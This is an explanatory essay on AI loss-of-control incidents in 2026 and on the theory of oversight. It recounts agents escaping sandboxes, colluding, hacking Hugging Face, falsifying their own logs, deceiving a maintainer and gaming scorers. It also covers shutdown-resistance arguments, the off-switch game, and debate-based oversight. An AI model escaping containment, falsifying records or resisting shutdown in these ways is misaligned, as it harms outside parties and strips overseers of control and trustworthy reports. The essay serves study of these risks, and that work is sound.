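David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. He has a point about fixed costs, because an evaluator who works inside a laboratory costs about the same whether the laboratory has 50 employees or 5,000. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where to draw that line, and a start-up could reasonably want to know that before it supports the plan.

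Slowing down may also hurt AI companies less than they suggest. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, thinks a slower pace suits the laboratories because every new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Its shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay to its next model. A favourable broker's report and the company's inclusion in a major share index came out the same day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but the delay did not stop the shares from rising. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

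Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it tries to lead the industry by example while staying near the front. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages other companies to copy both its safety practices and its speed. He thinks those practices are inadequate, and that the good example therefore isn't worth the extra competition. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators, and both companies went on building more powerful models.

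Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees may understand the models better than anyone, but they don't make that decision. By early December, Congress had passed no law on any of this.

Anthropic's managers will face that decision again in January 2027. No particular accident prompted the delay that began in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the company says it will wait longer if its safeguards still aren't good enough. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. If the safeguard improvements are unfinished in January and a rival has just released a better model, Anthropic will have to choose between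 resuming on schedule and keeping its promise to wait, while no law requires its competitors to wait.

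## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about control?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training because their agents had broken into computer systems without being told to. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill. In the largest break-in, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The companies had the authority to stop their agents at any time and good reasons to do so, so these cases are mainly evidence about whether people could intervene in time.

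### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text. The agents were allowed to attack only that software. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

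Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had got out broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, largely through its own AI-based defences, and cut off access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

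OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, asking whether its data was safe. After an alert about odd activity inside its network, it first found evidence on 20 July that its agents had carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier.

It had also had warnings since May, as its report acknowledges.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service that supplied their software packages | An internal team saw some of this |
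| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Staff looked into an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, tightened access and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Noticed nothing until 19 July |

On 27 June the monitoring raised an alert, and people with the power to stop the test decided to let it run. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's attorney general, who later sued the company, staff thought the activity was part of the test. That mistake is understandable, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, and whoever gets the alert has to tell whether the hacking is authorised.

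The events of early July match the third of the four degrees of losing control, a failed attempt to stop a system. OpenAI removed the agents' route to the internet and believed it had solved the problem, but agents were back online within two days of restarting. The events did not reach the fourth degree, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening. It began shutting down the tests on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down another version of a model from the same family.

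Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the scorer did not read the records.

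Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people. But investigators read the same records, so the retailer stores the refund agent's logs where the agent can't edit them.

The harm was small relative to the scale of the attack. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests. But California says the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. OpenAI had switched off safety filters for its own agents, but the team complained that the filters on leading AI models blocked its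 requests for help analysing the attack.

OpenAI was also a victim of its own agents, which read 956 stored secrets in its internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research computing cluster, which set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

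ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

### Anthropic's models, a British test and Medicare

Anthropic searched its own records soon after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so it took about three months to come to light. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, analyses these cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

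Claude had permission to solve hacking exercises in what its instructions called a simulation with no internet access. It did have internet access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with its outside testing partners. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected with the test. It had written in its reasoning that this would be an attack and "not okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged.

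The false instruction makes it hard to judge how much of this was the model's fault. A person told that a building is a film set might also smash a window there, though a careful person who began to doubt it would stop and ask. No one was monitoring the runs live, so Claude had nobody to ask. The partners could have found the open connection before the first run, and Anthropic could have tested for it. They misunderstood who was responsible for checking the environment, and the same problem arises when a contract leaves it unclear who monitors a refund agent's refusal rates.

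A person stopped the most serious action in the British tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions that IST counts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer recognized the deception and rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of harm.

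The maintainer's refusal is probably the clearest success for a human in the loop in any of these cases. The code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval, and the maintainer knew the project well and could read the code first. The refund clerk with 14 seconds per case has hardly any of these advantages. But we can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers would catch such an attempt. This maintainer had also never agreed to act as a safeguard in a British government test.

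In June an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September, and it was then discussed at a parliamentary hearing. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal had no reason to check what the agent had opened or fix the weakness it had used.

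### What the test conditions limit

IST points out that in all the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some path to the internet. The paths and the numbers differed a good deal.

| Tests | Size | Unauthorised activity | Path to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face | Closed, but the agents found a way out |
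| Anthropic's review | 141,006 runs | 6 runs | Left open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 runs | 10 runs | Open on purpose |

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it could do, for example if a criminal got round them. OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It may well be right, but the outside researchers did not set out to confirm the claims in its report. In any case, the incidents are poor evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent would do. The refund agent has an achievable task, and its developer would presumably leave the safeguards on.

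The incidents are better evidence about containment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on access can protect people even from a system whose aims nobody can trust. OpenAI's test depended on such limits because the company had turned off many of its other safeguards. The limits failed, though OpenAI had not applied them very strictly. Many agents shared one password for a service that could itself reach the internet, which is hard to reconcile with giving each system only the access it needs. Supporters of access controls can fairly say that OpenAI's were weak, but OpenAI is one of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, and a retailer would probably do no better.

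The small share of affected runs is also only limited reassurance. Six of Anthropic's runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500, but many of the others may have had no open connection, so Claude could not have reached a real system in them. If so, the rate among runs where it could have done so would be higher. In the British tests, where every agent had internet access, 8% of runs contained unsanctioned actions, but 122 runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the institute had chosen tasks that involve hacking.

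OpenAI's figures show how much an agent's situation can affect its behavior. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. But according to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. These agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Anyone who had tested such agents one at a time, on tasks they could solve, might reasonably have concluded that they almost never attack outsiders.

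### A step towards takeover, an accident or a human failure?

Commentators agree on most of the facts about Hugging Face and draw very different conclusions from them.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, sees the incident as a warning that people are losing control. Platformer quotes her as saying it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was struck by the number of agents, their cooperation, their willingness to deceive and their readiness to give up their own chance of passing to help the group. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside the company that built them. From there they could draw in newer, more capable models and weaken the monitoring. She expects agents will probably be able to set up such a presence within six months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that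 AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people do.

Cotra's reading accounts for behaviour that is hard to explain as an ordinary software fault. The agents divided up work, assigned one another tasks and recruited volunteers for risky experiments. The investigators' search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, but none did. Cotra's reading doesn't explain as well why the episode ended so easily. The agents were trying to get a passing grade, and IST sees no sign that any of them was pursuing a broader goal. Activity fell on 12 and 13 July, partly because many agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI shut down the rest soon after it found out. "More than 50% of the way" is a judgement about danger, not a measurement, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones already taken.

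However, the investigation by Cotra's team did not cover the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which matters most for her scenario. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, notes that the public evidence does not rule out agents having left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubts that they did. OpenAI says it removed every foothold it knew of and began rebuilding the cluster.

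The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, takes a calmer view. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its central idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow argued in 1984 that in some complex technologies, small faults will eventually combine in unexpected ways, even under flawless management. The article compares the agents to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team, and FAI thinks society should learn from the agents' attack in the same way.

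The comparison with the worm fits several features of the case. A shared software service, impossible tasks, leaked passwords and a persistent model were each fairly unremarkable, and the damage came from their combination. FAI also admits that the response to the worm was slow. The first emergency team had four part-time workers, and a working international network wasn't in place until about 2005.

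But two months of warnings preceded this accident, and flawless management would have caught them. Someone could have stopped the test on 27 June. FAI published its article nine days before OpenAI's technical report described those warnings, which may be why the article omits them. Perrow also drew a harsher lesson than FAI does, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. And calling something an accident does not excuse the person who caused it. A court convicted Robert Morris, the student, of a federal crime.

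In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio rejects the idea of machine rebellion altogether and blames decisions by people. OpenAI switched off the safety mechanisms and gave the agents unsolvable tasks and an indirect connection to the internet. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Salvaggio also objects to treating the 1,200 agents as independent minds. About 95% of them were the same research model, so running it many times gave the same mistake many chances to happen.

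Salvaggio explains well why the attack was possible, and he identifies people who could have prevented it. But he is wrong that OpenAI did not monitor the test. Its monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both times. A fairer criticism is that the monitoring was inadequate, as the company has admitted. This correction would strengthen his argument, because people had the information and still let the test continue.

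He says less about why the agents kept going after writing that the attack was out of scope. He argues that developers train models to persist until they reach a checkable result, so they should expect persistence. OpenAI did train the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, but it evidently did not expect this behavior. If developers can't foresee what their training will lead a model to do, it is reasonable to worry about misalignment, whatever one thinks about machine minds.

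The three readings conflict less than their titles suggest, because a company can make avoidable mistakes with a complex system that has also become harder to contain. The record most directly supports Salvaggio's explanation of why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack. That explanation offers little reassurance about human control, which has to work even when people misread alerts and hurry to restart their tests.

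### Warning levels and unreliable counts

IST has its own scale for cases like these, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (the means of control are fundamentally compromised). An indicator is behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, such as deception, manipulation or acquiring resources without permission, and an indication is documented evidence that such behaviour has occurred. Incidents reach Level 2 when they spread from a test environment to real systems and several indications point to the same indicator.

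IST placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at Level 2 because agents in all of them acquired resources without permission and acted on real systems. It considered the British case the most worrying because the agent combined hacking with manipulating a person.

The scale is useful for comparing behaviour, but it doesn't measure well how much control people still had. Six Claude runs, a coordinated attack by 700 agents, and the malicious code that a maintainer refused are all at the same level, although the last was the only case in which a person stopped the action before it did harm. IST made its assessment on 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI fully described how its agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. That evidence might justify a higher level.

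The Loss of Control Observatory counts cases from outside laboratory tests that users have described in posts. These posts can reveal problems that developers haven't published, but the number of posts is a bad measure of how often agents misbehave. Suppose a million people use agents, 1% of them see one disobey an instruction, and 1% of those post about it, which produces 100 posts. If the number of users later triples and news about rogue agents makes people twice as likely to post, there will be 600 posts, even though the same share of users see an agent disobey. Users may also leave out the instruction that caused the problem, or invent the story, and the count misses agents that hide what they did.

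Published incidents are a little easier to check. The security company Manifold lists 59 cases through October in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in making them look alarming. But the Anthropic and Medicare cases both took more than 70 days to become public, which is consistent with the reported delay.

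### Who is investigating?

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's permission. METR and Redwood Research, which supplied the three researchers, took no money for it, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, which mostly covers a single week. There was also so much text that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to help analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but said they might have missed some. The National Transportation Safety Board did not need Uber's consent to investigate the crash in Tempe, but no agency with similar powers examines AI incidents in the United States.

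Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the root causes of the worst ones, The Decoder reported.

American politicians started asking questions within weeks. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative order on 30 September. His office says OpenAI answered with a 14-page letter that covered facts it had already published and did not include the documents he had asked for.

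Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking California's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the figure of 80 counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responds that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

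California is asking a court to order an end to the conduct, the surrender of any profits from it, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names. The penalties could reach a total of $400,000 if the court treats each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded. A penalty of $400,000 would hardly matter to OpenAI, so the effect on its future behaviour may depend on how the court counts violations.

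The most useful allegation for judging control concerns an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. According to the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had reduced its detection time from days to minutes, and the longest delay was now waiting for people to act. An automatic stop would have prevented most of that delay, but it would also have interrupted some harmless runs.

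### Disclosures from October to December

In September, OpenAI introduced a new way of reporting safety problems and disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). More disclosures can mean that agents are escaping more often or that people are looking harder. The delays suggest that searches of old records explain at least part of the increase.

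At the end of October, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to the company's cloud computing account. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

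An AI agent that breaks into a company may be fully under the control of a criminal who sent it, in which case the problem is misuse rather than loss of control. The distinction matters for deciding who should answer for the damage, but the victim needs the same defences either way and may have to act before it knows who is responsible, as Hugging Face had to in July.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the assessment, they can see internal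 models, source code and monitoring systems. This is much better access than three people had for six days in the summer, and it begins before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI can still end the arrangement, because the White House accord it cites as one reason for the assessments is voluntary.

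## Could people control systems more capable than themselves?

OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it understood what they were doing. Overseers might not get the chance to do the same with a system that understood its situation better than they did.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined machines that never died and sharpened their wits by talking to one another. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's views on intelligent machines, reads such remarks as partly ironic and notes that he had in mind intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes another of his broadcasts from the same year,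 in which he said that people should feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not say what might stop people from doing this.

### Why a machine might resist the off switch

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested a reason in 2008, and Nick Bostrom put it in a more general form in 2012. Their argument has four steps:

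1. An AI system acts to achieve some goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running.
3. A sufficiently capable system will take this into account.
4. It therefore has a reason to keep people from switching it off, whatever its goal is.

Stuart Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The argument does not assume that the robot has a survival instinct or is hostile to people. Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to other things that help with most goals, such as money and computing power. The general idea is called instrumental convergence.

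Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to clear 2,000 claims between nine and five. If the clerk pauses it at three o'clock, about 500 claims will remain. An agent whose only goal was to clear the queue would do better if she never paused it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this step as true almost by definition, because a shutdown before the end makes any goal that takes time harder to reach. That is right, but it shows only that a shutdown has a downside for the system. The refund agent might also aim to do what the retailer's staff ask, and resisting the clerk would defeat that aim.

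In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two gaps in the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown because staying on serves their goals. First, a system may have many goals, and nobody can tell whether staying on serves them all without knowing what they are and how much each counts. Second, people most fear a system that refuses to stop even though carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back most goals that involve people, so the argument needs a further premise that the system doesn't care about people or cares more about something else.

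A system that avoids shutdown also would not necessarily take control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed in simplified mathematical models that the best strategy for most goals avoids shutdown, because shutdown closes off every other option. A system following such a strategy would disempower humanity if it had to do so to stay on. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such systems would gather resources at others' expense. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he doubts that it helps much in predicting what a system will do, since it is often impossible to tell which option brings more power without knowing the system's goals. He thinks the idea is more predictive for a system with a good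 chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The instrumental argument gives a reason to expect some AI systems to resist human control. It is strongest for the most capable systems, but it doesn't establish how likely resistance is. A developer who relies on a system's other goals to outweigh its reason to resist needs evidence that the system has those goals, and both sides of the debate over "normal technology" expect tests to miss some misalignment.

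### Do today's models have goals?

A common objection is that language models have no stable goals to protect. A model's aim comes from its instructions, so someone who asks for a poem and then a tax calculation gives it two unrelated aims. If the user closes the window while a chatbot is halfway through a letter, the chatbot doesn't appear to lose anything.

The reply is that a goal only needs to last as long as the task. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying only to get a passing grade. In the experiments Thorstad reviews, some leading models kept working on a task after learning that they were about to be shut down, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this. The experiments show that models can resist shutdown without any lasting wish to survive. They also suggest that much of the resistance comes from confusion about what the user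 wants, which is easier to fix than such a wish would be.

A system with a short-lived goal has little reason to plan for next month. This currently gives people some protection against losing control, but companies want agents that can work for weeks without help, and an agent that pursues one goal for weeks has more reason to avoid being interrupted.

Another version of the instrumental argument concerns situations that a system never met in training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that would have served it equally well in training. In their model, many more of those goals favour staying on than shutting down. Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work this way, because people and current models apply what they learn to new cases. A person who has learned not to steal will probably leave an unattended albino snake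 alone, even if nobody taught her about albino snakes. Thorstad is right to reject the assumption, but a system can know the rule and still misjudge the case, as Claude did when it mistook the real internet for a staged one.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a kind of system that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They modelled the problem as a game between a person and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her, though it isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

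Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the robot can expect:

- from acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- from switching itself off: 0
- from deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best to defer to the person deciding whether to switch it off, because her decision gives it information it doesn't have. If it disabled its off switch, it would lose that information.

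Now suppose she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

Deferring is better than switching off, which has a value of 0, only if *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1, so the robot should switch itself off.

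A robot that is already certain the action is worth +10 learns nothing from her. If she never errs, deferring gets it the same 10 as acting. If she can err, deferring gets it 10 − 10*e*, so it does better by ignoring her. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate she has to be:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Deferring is best if she errs less than |
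|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better than acting |

Suppose a retailer's human reviewer catches 60% of a robot's errors and wrongly questions 5% of its correct actions. If the robot is 90% confident that an action is correct, it should consult her, because deferring is worth 7.75 and acting is worth 7. At 99% confidence, deferring is worth about 9.3 and acting 9.7, so a robot designed only to serve the retailer's interests would act without consulting her.

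Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off switch. But a system much more capable than people might judge that no adult is fit to switch it off either, and it could be mistaken.

### What the result depends on

The most demanding assumption is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists this among the principles behind the game, along with two others: the robot starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. In this model, a robot with some other goal has no reason to take a person's objection as a sign that it has made a mistake. The game therefore describes a system that would accept correction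 but does not show how to build one.

The robot also has to be uncertain enough that people can easily correct it, but not so uncertain that it becomes useless because it keeps asking about things it should know. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to act.

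The answer also depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly assume that people err when little is at stake and judge large matters well, whereas the example above uses the same error rate for everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of beliefs or errors. The case of the pilots who shut down an engine because of one false message suggests that people can err badly when much is at stake.

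Thorstad is more hopeful. He thinks an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that carrying on would be terrible, so only a system almost wholly indifferent to people would ignore it. He writes that his dog doesn't always obey him either, "but he will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, while developers have had only a few years to shape AI systems, and because the worry is about systems that, unlike dogs, could outwit the people controlling them.

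Other researchers try to remove the reason for resisting. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. In Thorstad's example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while Cullen's agent is as likely to choose the short game as the long one. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax". The name is fair, but the ordinary agent gets its extra coins by prolonging its own operation, which is the habit the researchers want to remove. Nobody knows how large the tax would be for a system that does useful work, because researchers have so far tested the method mostly on toy problems like this one.

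### Supervising work that people can't check

The off-switch game is reassuring only if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one, which is least likely when the system knows more than they do. Researchers call the search for solutions to this problem "scalable oversight", which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

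One approach is to break the work into parts that people can check. If an AI agent writes a 10,000-line program, a reviewer could divide it into 100 pieces of 100 lines. In a more elaborate version, recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder tasks. But small errors add up. A reviewer who judges each piece correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting all 100 right. Some faults also appear only when the pieces are combined, for example if one part outputs prices in dollars and another treats them as cents.

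In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who is right. The refund agent might claim that it paid out $120,000 on 2,000 refunds today, while a second system, the critic, says the total is wrong. The agent then has to give a total for each half of the day's refunds, and the critic picks the half it disputes. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way, and after 11 rounds they are arguing about one refund, which the clerk judging the debate can look up. A capable critic can always lead her to a false entry if the agent's total was false, but not if it was true.

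The clerk can settle a question about 2,000 refunds by checking one. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle problems that might take far longer to solve directly. But few real disagreements can be reduced to a single point that a judge can check. A judge can't determine whether a new drug is worth developing by looking up a record, and a long argument may contain a mistake that neither debater can locate.

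A third approach has AI do the judging. Older, weaker models that people have reason to trust can check a new model's output faster than any person could. Developers can then use their verdicts to train the new model. If this works, the new model can supervise its successor, and so on.

### How well do these methods work?

The best recent evidence on human judges is moderately encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific subjects that few of them knew well. Two copies of the same AI model argued for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy did not improve. Groups of judges did best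 when their votes were weighted, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

But people who guess between two answers are right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy would be poor for anyone overseeing a dangerous system. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on code and logic problems. A critic helped the judge in three pairs, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by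 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique brought most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the condition makes sense, and the retailer's clerk would also need to check objections instead of just summarising them.

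Very weak judges may do better with advisers who cooperate than with advisers who debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Advisers who cooperate may also agree on a wrong answer if they share a blind spot.

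These experiments all tested finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate while training a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model gradually learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers.

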